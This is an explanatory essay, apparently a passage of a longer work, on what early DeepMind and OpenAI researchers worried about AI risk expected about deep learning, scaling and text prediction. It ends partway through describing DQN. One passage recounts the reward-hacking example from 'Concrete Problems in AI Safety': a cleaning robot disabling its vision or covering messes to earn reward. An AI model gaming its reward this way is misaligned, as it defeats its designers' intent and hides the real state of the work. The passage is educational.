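# Betting on deep learning and betting on scaling: what early DeepMind and OpenAI researchers worried about AI risk each expected

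## Background: the researchers, the two laboratories and the technical terms

Several of the researchers who worried early that advanced artificial intelligence could do great harm also expected it to be built with neural networks. Some of them worked at DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, and others at OpenAI, the San Francisco laboratory that later released ChatGPT. They shared this general expectation but disagreed about what to train the networks on and how much remained to be invented. Admirers now tend to credit them as a group with having predicted that neural networks would dominate the field.

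### The technical terms

A *neural network* consists of many simple units. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by an adjustable weight, adds up the results and passes a number on to other units. For example, a network that distinguishes photographs of cats from photographs of dogs takes in the brightness of every pixel and outputs the probability that the picture shows a cat. At the start the weights are random, so the answers are no better than guesses. A training program then gives the network a labelled photograph, measures how far off its answer was, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After millions of these adjustments, the network can sort photographs that were not in the training set, even though nobody wrote rules for telling cats from dogs.

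*Deep learning* is the training of neural networks with many layers, where each layer works on the output of the one before. During training, the early layers of the cat network come to respond to edges, later ones to things like ears, and the last ones to whole animals, without programmers assigning these roles. The term describes a type of system and very little else, so two people can both believe in deep learning and disagree completely about what data the network should get and what should count as an error.

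In *reinforcement learning*, a program called the agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward when things go well, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to the reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) uses the example of an office-cleaning robot. If the robot is rewarded when it sees no messes, it may learn to mop, but it may also learn to disable its own vision so that it finds none. Deep reinforcement learning combines reinforcement learning with deep learning by using a deep network to choose the agent's actions.

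A *language model* estimates which piece of text comes next. After "she put the kettle on the", a good model gives "stove" a high probability and "giraffe" a tiny one. The model writes by picking a likely word, adding it to the text and predicting again. Almost any text can serve as training material, because the real next word is there to check each guess against.

*Pretraining* means training a model on a large general body of data before adapting it to a particular job. A firm that wants to sort its customers' emails into complaints and orders could train a network from scratch on its own few thousand emails, but the results would probably be disappointing. It will usually do better to take a model already trained on billions of words from the web and train it a little further on the emails.

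*Compute* is the amount of calculation used in training. Researchers measure it in single operations or in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10^19 operations. A network with twice as many weights needs roughly twice the compute for each training example, so doubling both the network and the number of examples roughly quadruples the total compute. Even specialists misjudge how much compute a project will need. In its account of a quarrel with its co-founder Elon Musk, OpenAI recalls that in 2017 its project to build a player for the video game Dota turned out to need far more compute than the team had imagined.

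### The two laboratories, and two breakthroughs from elsewhere

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI. In his interview with Patel, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Legg defines AGI as a machine that can do the sorts of cognitive things people typically do. This was an unusual goal for a company at the time, and Legg remembers AGI as a fringe term.

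Two years later, a result from the University of Toronto changed many minds. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and researchers competed each year to write the program that best named what the photographs showed. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a deep network, soon known as AlexNet, which they had trained on two graphics cards of the kind people buy for video games. The right label was missing from its five best guesses on about 15 percent of the test pictures, compared with about 26 percent for the runner-up. Most of what they used was old, but the quantity of data and the cheap compute were new. Legg told Patel that ImageNet did much to attract investment to the field, and that DeepMind was not involved in it.

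OpenAI was founded in 2015. Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman wrote in *General Purpose Learning Machines* (2015) that the long "AI Winter" had ended and that a string of successes had won over many doubters. Backing neural networks was therefore less risky in 2015 than in 2010, and any praise for foresight should take that into account.

OpenAI was, from the start, partly a bet against DeepMind. Musk and Sam Altman spent weeks discussing their fears about AI before they co-founded OpenAI, Fortune (2026) reports, and according to ABC News it began as a nonprofit with Musk as its main funder. Both reports cover Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, in which each side has an interest in looking like the responsible one, but emails from the period confirm that one of the fears was about DeepMind. *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016* (Tom's Hardware) quotes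 Musk as writing that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". Sutskever, who had left Google to help start OpenAI, and co-founder Greg Brockman told Musk in a later email that they too were concerned that Hassabis could create an AGI dictatorship.

Researchers at Google, outside DeepMind, published a network design called the transformer in 2017 and tested it mainly on translation. Earlier networks for text usually processed one word at a time and carried a running summary forward. In a transformer, the calculation for each word can draw directly on other words in the passage, with more weight on the most relevant ones. In "Anna shut the drawer and locked it", the calculation for "it" can give a large weight to "drawer". Because these calculations don't have to wait for a summary of the earlier words, a computer can process a whole training passage at once, which suits graphics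 chips and makes very large networks practical. OpenAI built its language models on this design, including GPT-3 in 2020.

### Who was worried, and on what evidence

People who turned out to be right tend to remember their earlier views as more accurate than they were, so this report separates two kinds of evidence. A *record of the time* is a dated document from before anyone knew the outcome. A *later recollection* is a person's account, given after the outcome, of what they had believed before it. A person can reasonably be counted in the early worried group if, in a record from before GPT-3, they treat grave harm from very capable AI as a real possibility that needs work in advance.

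Legg clearly counts as worried about AI risk. In a 2011 interview with the blogging site LessWrong, which TIME cites for his forecast of human-level AI, he ranked AI as his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen close behind. He said the chance of human extinction within about a year of human-level AI might be 5 percent or might be 50, and that nobody had a good estimate. He also doubted that anyone could work out in theory how to make such a system safe before building it, because he thought abstract analysis would be very shaky without a concrete understanding of how the system would work.

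Legg's later recollections fit this record. He told Patel that he had worried about AGI safety well before DeepMind, and that the company's first safety hire came in "2013 or so" and agreed to work on it only part-time. The man had already published on AGI safety, but he feared that dropping all his other research would hurt his career. Legg is the only source for this story, and he told it long afterwards, but it plausibly shows how little standing the subject had, even inside a company whose founder cared about it.

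Dario Amodei, who later led research at OpenAI and then co-founded Anthropic, took AI risk seriously but did not accept the standard story of how it would unfold. In October 2013, as a post-doc in biophysics at Stanford, he joined a strategy discussion with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked on the dangers of superhuman AI. MIRI (2014) published a transcript and a summary of the disagreements. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow there, described an AI that optimises for the number of smiling faces instead of for human happiness, and so covers the universe with smiling faces. Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford graduate student, found that whole class of failures implausible. In the transcript, Amodei also doubts that an AI would be dangerous merely because it contained perception modules whose inner workings nobody understood. But he immediately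 agreed with Yudkowsky that an error in a system that modifies itself could distort its future purpose.

By June 2016 he was at Google Brain, one of Google's research groups, and a lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The paper is about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. Amodei and colleagues sort these by where the design goes wrong:

- The designer may write down the wrong goal, so that the robot knocks over a vase on its way to the mess, or covers the mess up.
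- The designer may have the right goal but be unable to check it often enough. The robot can't ask about every object before it throws something out.
- The goal may be right while the learning goes badly. The robot experiments with a wet mop near an electrical outlet, or carries office habits into a factory.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sets aside scenarios of superintelligence because they tend to produce imprecise speculation, and its authors expected AI to be overwhelmingly beneficial. The paper is therefore solid evidence that they were concerned about safety, but poor evidence that they were concerned about extinction. It is also a useful guide to the kind of AI they had in mind. They thought accident research was becoming more urgent because of the promise of reinforcement learning, the growing complexity of agents and their environments, and the trend towards autonomy. They thought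 systems that only output a recommendation, such as speech systems, had relatively little potential for harm. They worried mainly about agents that act, and a program that only produced text would have been a low priority.

Hassabis is a less clear-cut case. *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis is setting up an ethics board inside Google* (9to5Google, 2014) reported, citing a magazine profile, that the board would consider the dangers of AI. In January 2015 all three DeepMind founders signed a public call for research on making AI robust and beneficial, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk.

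That signature, which people often cite, is very weak evidence. The letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is a mild text about reaping benefits and avoiding "potential pitfalls". Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory, and the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia also signed it. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, who drafted the research agenda attached to the letter, thank Hassabis for his feedback, which is slightly stronger evidence.

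Hassabis's own words are better evidence that he belongs in the group. In their 2015 essay, he and his colleagues wrote that everyone should think "very seriously" about the safety and ethics of AI. They also played down the doomsday images in the press and said human-level AI was not imminent. They expected the remaining problems to take a generation of researchers, and were glad this would leave time to work on safety questions. *DeepMind boss admits 'risks' of AI* (2018) records that by March 2018 Hassabis was speaking in public about how hard it is to decide how to control such systems and what values they should have. However, nothing in these documents comes near Legg's willingness to put the chance of extinction as high as 50 percent.

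The record of Sutskever's early concern about AI risk is thinner and mostly private. He also signed the 2015 letter, while still at Google. On 2 January 2016, a few weeks after OpenAI's launch, he wrote to his co-founders about an article on the danger of openness. It argued that if AI could improve very suddenly, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware. Sutskever concluded, in a sentence that OpenAI later quoted against Musk, that "it will make sense to start being less open" as AI came closer. This is limited evidence that he feared losing control of AI, because he was summarising someone else's argument, and his remark to Musk about an AGI dictatorship concerned who would hold power. But he was ready to change his laboratory's policy because of the danger, so he can be counted among the researchers worried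 about AI risk from 2016, though with less confidence than Legg can.

Many people did as much or more for deep learning with no recorded worry about AI risk, including LeCun and, in these years, Yoshua Bengio, whose Montreal group was among the most important in the field. A former student recalls that Bengio attributed the alarm to people reading too much science fiction, and that fellow students had hardly thought about the question. Bengio and Hinton became prominent for their warnings only around 2023. Worry about AI risk also didn't reliably lead people to neural networks. At the 2013 meeting, Yudkowsky, the most alarmed person in the room, held that a safe AI would have to rest on lawful probabilistic reasoning and a transparent statement of its goals. Steinhardt replied that logical approaches were unlikely to scale to human level.

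Legg, Hassabis, Amodei and Sutskever all feared advanced AI and backed neural networks. We can infer almost nothing from a researcher's fear of advanced AI about what they expected it to be made of. Even if they backed neural networks, we know little about how they expected those networks to become intelligent. People who say the four were right about deep learning could therefore mean that they were right to back neural networks, or that they were right about how the networks would become intelligent.

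## Four claims that "being right about deep learning" can mean

Someone who said in 2015 that neural networks would lead to general AI could have believed that most of the inventing was still to come or, much more boldly, that researchers already had nearly everything they needed and should spend their money on bigger computers and more data. Splitting this idea into four claims is useful because a person can accept some of them and reject others.

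### The claims, and what would count against each

The *deep learning bet* is the commitment to many-layered neural networks, trained on data, as the route to general AI. It leaves open which designs and training goals are needed. This makes the bet hard to lose, since backers whose first design fails can try another. They would lose it if networks of every design stopped improving at vision, speech and language while something else, such as programs that reason with explicit logical rules, kept improving. They would lose part of it if networks had to be combined with such programs. Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist, expects this. In *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026), an article on the news site Transformer, he compares a language model to a net that keeps some small holes however densely you weave it. His company combines language models with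 symbolic reasoning.

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, named the *weak scaling hypothesis* in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). It is the view that components grow more capable with size, but that researchers must still find the right algorithms one by one. Someone who holds it expects, for example, that long-term memory and exploring unfamiliar places will need separate inventions, and that each will work better when made bigger. The hypothesis would be less plausible if well-designed components stopped improving as they grew, or if a single plain network, trained on enough data, learned an ability that researchers had expected to need its own algorithm.

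The *strong scaling hypothesis* is that once a scalable architecture exists, larger networks trained on more and broader data will develop the remaining abilities by themselves. An architecture is the pattern in which a network's units connect, and a scalable one keeps improving as it grows. The plainest evidence against the hypothesis would be that errors stop falling even when researchers increase the network, the data and the compute a hundredfold. Subtler evidence would be an ability that stays absent while errors keep falling, then appears at once when somebody adds a new mechanism. Believers can always reply that a slightly larger network would have succeeded, so for a fair test, somebody has to name the ability and the network's size in advance. Hardly anyone had done this, and Branwen knew of nobody who had predicted quantitatively where GPT-3's abilities would arrive.

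The *text-prediction bet* is the further claim that the compute is best used to train models to predict the next piece of text. It would fail if another training goal, such as predicting video, produced more general ability from the same compute, or if useful text ran out while the models were still poor.

### Which claims entail which

If the strong scaling hypothesis is true, larger neural networks will reach general AI, so the deep learning bet is also right. It is therefore inconsistent to be more confident of strong scaling than of deep learning. But deep learning could be right without strong scaling. In 2015 a researcher could consistently have given the deep learning bet a 60 percent chance and strong scaling a 5 percent chance, on the grounds that neural networks were the right basis for general AI but the important designs were still missing.

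The names "weak" and "strong" are a little misleading, because a strong claim normally implies the weak one, but these two hypotheses conflict. People who hold the weak scaling hypothesis agree that size helps, but they think researchers must still invent the missing algorithms, which anyone who holds the strong hypothesis denies. Both hypotheses could be wrong, for instance if networks stopped improving with size, and even then the bet on deep learning might still be right.

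The strong scaling hypothesis also doesn't specify what to train on. "More and broader data" could equally mean text, video or thousands of simulated worlds. In the *October 2019 Gwern.net newsletter* (2019), which Branwen wrote before GPT-3, the first two items under the heading "Matters Of Scale" are DeepMind's player for the video game StarCraft II and OpenAI's robot hand that solves a Rubik's cube. Neither learned by predicting text. Someone who followed scaling closely in 2019 and fully accepted the strong hypothesis could still have put their money into robots.

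Betting on text also doesn't commit anyone to strong scaling. Programs predicted text long before deep learning, by counting which words tend to follow which, but the text-prediction bet is about what to do with a large network and a large computer, so it presupposes the deep learning bet. Its backers may still expect a good text predictor to be only one part of general AI. Branwen himself thought GPT was a big part of general AI but not all of it, and suggested that engineers could plug models like GPT-3 into robots and other agents to supply an understanding of language and the world.

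### Branwen's argument and his earlier doubts

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen starts the case for the strong hypothesis by observing that networks learn shortcuts first. A network that sees a few thousand sums can memorise the answers. Branwen reckons it could probably store tens of thousands of them in the space needed to encode the method of addition. Text from the whole internet contains far more sums than that, so the memorised table becomes too large, and eventually the most compact way to predict the answers is to add. Branwen thinks the same pressure can produce more impressive abilities, provided the network is large enough to hold them and the data is varied enough to make the shortcuts fail.

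GPT-3 was his main evidence. It has 175 billion weights, about 117 times as many as its predecessor GPT-2, and OpenAI trained it only to predict the next piece of internet text. When users gave it a few examples of a task, such as unscrambling words, it could often solve new ones. Nobody had designed it to learn tasks this way. This is a real problem for the weak hypothesis, because learning to learn was one of the abilities that seemed to need special machinery. But it falls far short of proving the strong hypothesis, because GPT-3 had acquired only one surprising ability, and predicting that the rest would follow was extrapolation.

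The extrapolation used a scaling law, a fitted formula relating a model's prediction error to its size, data or compute. Branwen took the version

error = 2.57 × C^−0.048

where C is the training compute in petaflop/s-days. GPT-3 used 3,640 of these, which gives an error of about 1.73. A tenfold increase in compute lowers the error by only about 10 percent, but it does so again at each further tenfold increase, at least for as long as the formula holds. If larger models began to do worse than the formula predicts, researchers would say that the curve was bending.

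Branwen had expected the curve to bend. He writes that GPT-3's size surprised him because he had expected closer to 100 billion weights, and that the results of several earlier large models had made him think further scaling might be hard to justify by then. GPT-3 had well over 100 billion weights, and its performance stayed on the curve.

When he became interested in AI in 2004, talk of scaling also struck him as numerology, because nobody then had a general algorithm that would use the extra compute. He says the idea looked more plausible every year after 2010, but one part of it, an argument he calls the pretraining thesis, still didn't convince him.

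In this argument, a program's error is the number of bits of information it still lacks about the next character. A program that guesses at random lacks 8 bits. Learning that "e" is common and "z" is rare reduces this to about 5, and learning to spell reduces it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits, the sentences begin to make sense. People lack about 0.7. (Branwen's intermediate figures are illustrations, not measurements.) By this stage, a good program differs from a person only in rare mistakes, such as predicting that ice cream will melt in the freezer. To avoid all of them, a program would have to know how freezers work, who is still alive in the story, and what the other guests at the dinner are plotting, so a perfect predictor would have to understand nearly everything.

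Branwen found the logic impeccable and remained unpersuaded. It reminded him of those algorithms that solve AI in theory but need a computer bigger than the universe. His specific worries bear on different claims:

- Training might require more text than exists. This is an objection to betting on text, and someone who planned to train on video could shrug it off.
- Abstract thought might need an entirely different architecture. This counts against strong scaling with the networks of the day, and it is more or less what the weak hypothesis predicts.
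- The model might go on absorbing facts forever without learning to reason. That would hurt the hope that text prediction leads to general AI, however large the network.

None of these worries concerns the deep learning bet, since Branwen could have held all of them while being certain that the first general AI would be a neural network.

He wrote his account of his doubts after GPT-3 had overturned them, and he was still adding notes to the essay in 2025. It is still more believable than most such recollections, because he concludes that he was wrong and the advocates of scaling were right.

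### Believing a claim and paying for it

Branwen thought that Google Brain and DeepMind had the hardware, money and people to build something like GPT-3, and lacked only the conviction. He thought DeepMind held the weak hypothesis, while Google Brain was too practical and short-term for such expensive speculation. He quotes Sutskever making a similar point, that the ideas already existed and the field needed data, compute and the conviction that they would work together. But Sutskever was speaking of *supervised* data, meaning examples that people have labelled with the right answers. His remark is good evidence that he believed in scale, but it is not evidence either way about whether he wanted to train on unlabelled text.

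A laboratory's spending depends on what it has to lose as well as on what it believes. OpenAI had nothing like DeepMind's funding from Google, and Branwen points out that it could never have beaten DeepMind at DeepMind's own approach, so it gave up little by trying another. If both laboratories had thought the strong hypothesis had a one in five chance of being true, it could still have been sensible for OpenAI to stake the company on it and for DeepMind to carry on as before. OpenAI's commitment therefore shows that its leaders took the hypothesis seriously, but not how probable they thought it was.

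DeepMind also used a lot of compute. OpenAI estimated that DeepMind used 1,860 petaflop/s-days to train its Go program AlphaGo Zero in 2017, about half of what GPT-3 used three years later. If willingness to pay for compute were enough to show belief in scaling, DeepMind would have shown it by then. The two laboratories differed more in what they used compute for than in their willingness to pay for it.

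People also often hold a belief without committing to it, and they usually risk little by doing so. Branwen was collecting results about scale in 2019, but he had no laboratory to direct and risked nothing if he was wrong. Judging whether someone anticipated large language models should take into account both what they believed and what they gave up for that belief.

### Enough power, or the fastest way there

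Another distinction is much older than deep learning. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), Hans Moravec, then a student of John McCarthy, argued that the computers of the day were about a million times too weak to match a human nervous system, and that this explained the disappointing progress of AI. He compared AI to early flight. Building an aeroplane with a feeble engine is very difficult, but with enough power even a shingle will fly, and engineers can improve the wings afterwards.

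McCarthy answered within three weeks. In his *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he doubted that a billion times more computing power would be enough, given the ideas then available. He also thought more power was unnecessary, because existing computers could reach human-level intelligence if programmed well enough. But he allowed that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's million-fold increase.

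McCarthy tested the claim that only computing power was missing. A slow computer can do whatever a fast one can, given enough time. He calculated from Moravec's figures that fully processing one picture should take 160,000 seconds, or a little under two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so if speed was all he lacked, he should already have been able to demonstrate machine vision, only slowly.

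The strong scaling hypothesis is that scaling is sufficient, not that it is the quickest way. A method that got the same results at a tenth of the cost would count against the second claim but would not refute the first. Scaling could also suffice in principle and still be hopelessly slow. Branwen estimates, in an extrapolation he calls irresponsible, that halving GPT-3's error through compute alone would take about 2.2 million times as much compute. He reasonably expected better algorithms and cheaper hardware to lower the cost, but then some of the progress would come from the algorithms.

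### Three people who don't fit

**Hans Moravec** is the easiest to over-credit. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he estimated the brain's computing power from that of the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times larger, which gives 10^14 instructions a second. Moravec then extrapolated the fall in the price of computing and concluded that machines this powerful would cost about $1,000 in the 2020s.

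Branwen thinks this forecast held up remarkably well, and lists Moravec among a handful of "diehard connectionists", or believers in neural networks, alongside Legg, Sutskever and Amodei. But the 1998 paper doesn't commit to neural networks. Moravec did expect learning to matter more as computers grew more powerful, and his examples of progress include speech recognition built on statistical tables, a theorem prover and the chess computer Deep Blue. He also expected that nobody would use a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to imitate a person, so AI would have to wait for cheap hardware. That prediction fits AlexNet, which ran on two gaming cards, better than GPT-3, whose training cost an estimated $5 million.

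Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that in 1974 he put the requirement at 10^12 operations a second and thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could reach it in about ten years. By the late 1990s he had raised the requirement a hundredfold and moved the date to about 2030. He had said all along that faster machines would let researchers try out rival schemes that were too slow to test, and find out which ones worked. This is close to the weak scaling hypothesis, in which compute is a tool for finding the right algorithms, although Moravec was not thinking only of neural networks. He was right about the importance of hardware, which is different from being right about what to run on it.

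**Richard Sutton**, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, is the author people quote most often in favour of scaling. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, looked back over 70 years of AI and concluded that general methods which use growing amounts of computation win in the long run, by a large margin. Researchers keep building their own knowledge into their programs, which helps for a while, until computers become cheap enough for a simpler method to overtake them. In chess, the simpler method was a massive search through possible moves. In speech recognition, it was statistics, which beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

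This is a claim about which of two approaches does better over decades. Sutton does not claim that compute is sufficient, and two of his main examples owed their original success to something other than deep learning. The two methods he favours are search and learning of any kind. He says researchers should build in only general methods that let a machine discover things for itself, but he leaves open how many of those methods they still have to find. He doesn't mention predicting text, although OpenAI had announced GPT-2 a month before. The essay therefore contains little of the argument for building GPT-3.

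Sutton himself does not draw that conclusion. In September 2025 he told Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, that language models start in the wrong place because they learn from what people have written and not from their own experience. He also said that their success with language had surprised him. So someone can be entirely convinced by the bitter lesson and still bet against language models trained on text. Michael Nielsen, in his notes on the essay, places Sutton at both the University of Alberta and DeepMind, the laboratory that is supposed to have missed the point.

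**Yann LeCun** has as good a claim as anyone to have been right about deep learning. He also called early for the general kind of learning that was a good part of what made GPT-3 work. Branwen borrows LeCun's picture of intelligence as a cake, in which learning from unlabelled data is the cake, labelled examples are the icing, and reinforcement learning is the cherry. GPT-3 learned from unlabelled data by predicting the next word, but LeCun did not choose text as the data to learn from.

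Transformer quotes LeCun as saying in 2025 that "just by scaling LLMs", or large language models, researchers would not get to human-level AI. The remark alone could be an objection to scaling or to relying on text, but his research suggests he objects to both. He wants a new architecture that would learn from sights and sounds as well as words. It would predict a compressed summary of what comes next rather than every pixel or word, and a companion system would act in the world and learn from the results. He made these statements long after GPT-3, so they are better evidence of his current views than of what he would have forecast in 2015.

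| Case | Deep learning bet | Weak scaling hypothesis | Strong scaling hypothesis | Text-prediction bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1976–2004 | No commitment | Close to it, but for any kind of program | No | Not discussed |
| Sutton, 2019 | Favours learning and search in general | Agrees that size helps; opposes building in separate mental abilities | Not claimed | Not discussed; rejected by 2025 |
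| LeCun, by 2025 | Yes | Broadly, since he wants new designs | No | No |
| Branwen, before GPT-3 | Nothing in his doubts counts against it | Shared its worry about missing architectures | Increasingly plausible, unproven | Unconvinced |
| Branwen, after GPT-3 | Yes | No | Largely persuaded | A big part of the answer |

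## DeepMind's early bet on neuroscience and reinforcement learning

In December 2009, about a year before he co-founded DeepMind, Shane Legg posted *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, his annual review of his predictions about AI. In it, he forecast when human-level AI would arrive and outlined what it would consist of. Much of that outline reappears in DeepMind's later work.

### Legg's forecast

Legg first plotted the speed of the world's fastest computers over 50 years and predicted that they would reach about 10^18 operations a second by 2020. The fastest machine of 2020, Fugaku in Japan, reached a little under half that speed, which is very close for a ten-year forecast of exponential growth. Legg concluded that a lack of computing power probably wouldn't stop anyone from building AGI, and that "the main question is whether we can find the right algorithms". Faster machines would still help,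 because researchers could use them to search for algorithms and could use less efficient ones.

GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train, provides a rough check on this. Legg mentions that in 2009 a PC with two high-end graphics cards could do about 10^13 operations a second. At that speed, training GPT-3 would have taken about 1,000 years. On a machine as fast as the one he predicted for 2020, it would have taken about four days. Legg was right that the hardware for something like GPT-3 was coming, but nothing in his post suggests using it to train one very large network.

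Legg had spent the year among neuroscientists at University College London, and the brain struck him as "a fairly sensible looking AGI design". In particular, it contained a system for temporal difference learning, a kind of reinforcement learning that programmers already used. A temporal difference learner keeps predicting how much reward is coming, and corrects an earlier prediction when a later one differs. For example, a chess player who thinks she is winning, but sees two moves later that she is losing, can revise her opinion of the earlier position without waiting for checkmate. Many people had told Legg that reinforcement learning had nothing to do with AGI. He replied in the comments under the post that its presence in the brain was a good hint that it could be an important part of a working design.

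Legg called the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, "the really tough nut to crack". He didn't expect neuroscientists' work on it to be much use to AGI researchers for at least five years. He guessed that machine learning would supply a substitute within ten years, and named several candidates. One was the deep belief network, an early form of deep learning that learns to model its input one layer at a time, without labels. So even in 2009, Legg relied on neuroscience for only part of the design and was counting on machine learning for the hardest component.

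Legg's post is evidence for a hedged version of the deep learning bet and for something close to the weak scaling hypothesis. He expected the substitute for cortex to be a generative model of things that unfold over time, meaning a model that can produce sequences like the ones it has learned from. GPT-3, a generative model of text, fits that description. But Legg never mentions text, he had several rival techniques in mind, and he thought of the model as one part of an agent that also learned from rewards, so the post isn't a forecast of language models.

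By 2009, Legg had been predicting for ten years that roughly human-level AGI would arrive in 2025. That year he worked out his probabilities more carefully. The most likely year was still about 2025, but the average was 2028 because he thought the 2030s were also fairly likely. He put 90 percent of the probability between 2018 and 2036.

Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, asked in the comments how Legg could be so sure when equally able people disagreed. He named Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, as one who disagreed very strongly. Legg answered that the few people he knew who followed both neuroscience and computer trends gave similar dates, though he admitted he might have picked a biased sample. About Tenenbaum he wrote, "Let's hope that he's right." Shulman's objection was a good one, because 18 years is a narrow range for an invention when, by Legg's own account, nobody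 yet understood its hardest part.

### Hassabis's proposal in 2010

Hassabis presented his own approach to AGI at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco on 14 August 2010. According to Hal Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* (2019), an article in The Economist's magazine 1843, he began by rejecting two established routes. One was to write down all the rules a thinking machine would need, which he thought hopeless because the brain's workings were too subtle to describe that way. The other was to copy the brain's physical wiring into a computer, which he compared to studying a computer's transistors to find out how Microsoft Excel works.

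He proposed to borrow the brain's general methods and ignore its wiring and particular rules. For example, he told the audience that recent studies showed the brain replays experiences during sleep and extracts general principles from them, and that AI researchers should build systems that do something similar.

Hodson wrote nine years after the talk, but an interview from two days before the talk is consistent with his account. In Kurzweil Library's *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence* (2010), Hassabis says that he wants the brain's algorithms, not the details of its neurons and chemicals, and that researchers who tried to copy the whole brain were at least 50 years from AGI. He also says that there was no good learning algorithm for getting from perception to concepts, such as from the sight of a thing to the idea of "what a city is, or how tall or heavy something is".

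Neither account of the talk has Hassabis recommending deep learning. In the interview, his example of a good brain-inspired system is HMAX, an object-recognition program that Tomaso Poggio developed at MIT. HMAX has layers modelled on the visual system, but its designers fixed much of what those layers do, whereas a deep network would learn it from errors. The abstract of a May 2014 talk by Hassabis, UCL ELLIS's *General Artificial Intelligence* (2014), explicitly describes DeepMind as combining the best of deep learning, reinforcement learning and systems neuroscience. He may well have favoured deep networks in 2010, since his co-founder took them seriously, but these records show it only after AlexNet had made them respectable.

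### The argument, premise by premise

Neither founder wrote the case out as a formal argument, but it is easy to assemble from what they did write:

1. The brain proves that a design for general intelligence exists.
2. The number of possible designs is enormous and very few of them work, so facts about the brain are valuable because they narrow the search.
3. An agent becomes intelligent by acting in a world and learning from what happens.
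4. Words are only empty symbols to a system that has never perceived or acted on the things they refer to, so language needs grounding.

Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues make the fullest case for neuroscience in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017). They call the brain "the only existing proof" that human-level general intelligence is possible, and they say working designs are probably very rare among possible designs. They think researchers can use neuroscience to find new algorithms and to decide which existing ones deserve more effort. They advise engineers to keep working on an algorithm that performs poorly in a computer if it turns out to be central to how the brain works.

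Legg had made the same point more mathematically, writing that the space that must contain a working design "contracts exponentially" as hints from neuroscience accumulate. For example, if each hint rules out half of the remaining designs, ten hints leave about one in a thousand.

This only works if the hints are correct and specific, and some were not. In 2009 Legg himself reported evidence that the brain used three different versions of temporal difference learning, so a programmer could choose any of them. Hodson adds that in 2018 Australian researchers questioned the findings of Hassabis's doctoral research.

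A deeper problem with using the brain as a guide is that one example proves general intelligence is possible but doesn't show how rare working designs are. There could be one or millions. If there are millions, researchers who follow the brain may miss an easier one. DeepMind's argument conflicts with the strong scaling hypothesis on this point. Someone who thinks nearly every design fails has little reason to expect a large, plain network to succeed, while someone who thinks many designs would work, given enough data and compute, has much less need of neuroscience.

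The 2017 paper argues that the brain does not learn by applying one principle throughout "a uniform and undifferentiated neural network", but has distinct systems for functions such as memory, language and cognitive control. This is a fair description of the brain, but an artificial system may not need the same divisions. If it does, a network might develop them during training without engineers building them in. Hassabis and his co-authors leave some room for this, since they treat resemblance to the brain as a guide and say that for an engineer "what works is ultimately all that matters".

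One of the four examples they chose was attention, the mechanism that lets a network select the most relevant information. They trace it to research on how primates look at a scene, and mention that it had recently improved machine translation. The transformer, which came out a month before the 2017 paper, relies on attention far more heavily. They had picked out the right component, but expected it to be one of many.

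The premise about acting led DeepMind to games. Hodson explains that games are self-contained and run much faster than real life. A program can play a game thousands of times without breaking anything, and the score serves as the reward.

DeepMind's original business plan listed the idea "that language is intelligence expressed" among "mistaken yet highly influential hypotheses", according to Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), excerpted in UX Magazine. Hassabis illustrated the problem for Mallaby with the AI of the 1990s. A system's database might contain the sentence "A dog has legs", but when the system saw a dog, nothing connected the word "legs" to the part of the picture that showed them.

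Of the four premises, only this one counts directly against the bet on text prediction. A researcher who rejected everything DeepMind believed about brain modules could still refuse to train on text alone, because text contains only words.

### Learning to play Atari

DeepMind's first famous system applied the premise about acting. Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind described the deep Q-network, or DQN, in 2013 and published a fuller version in Nature in 2015. DQN learned to play games for the Atari 2600, a console from the 1970s, using only the screen pixels and the score.

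DQN gets its name from *Q-learning*, a method from 1989 in which the program learns a value, Q, for every action it could take in every situation. The value is the total reward it can expect if it takes that action now and plays as well as it can afterwards. On a small board with a few hundred positions, the program can keep these values in a table. An Atari screen has far too many possible pictures for that, so DeepMind trained a deep network to estimate them. It learned like this:

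1. The program shrinks the last four screens to small grey images and gives them to the network. It uses four because a single still picture doesn't show which way the ball is moving.
2. The network outputs one value for each joystick action.
3. The program usually takes the action with the highest value. Sometimes it takes a random one, in case there is something better that it hasn't tried.
4. It stores what happened (the screens before, the action, the reward and the screens after) in a memory that holds the latest million such moments.
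5. It draws a random handful of moments from the memory and adjusts the network's weights to make its estimates for them more accurate.

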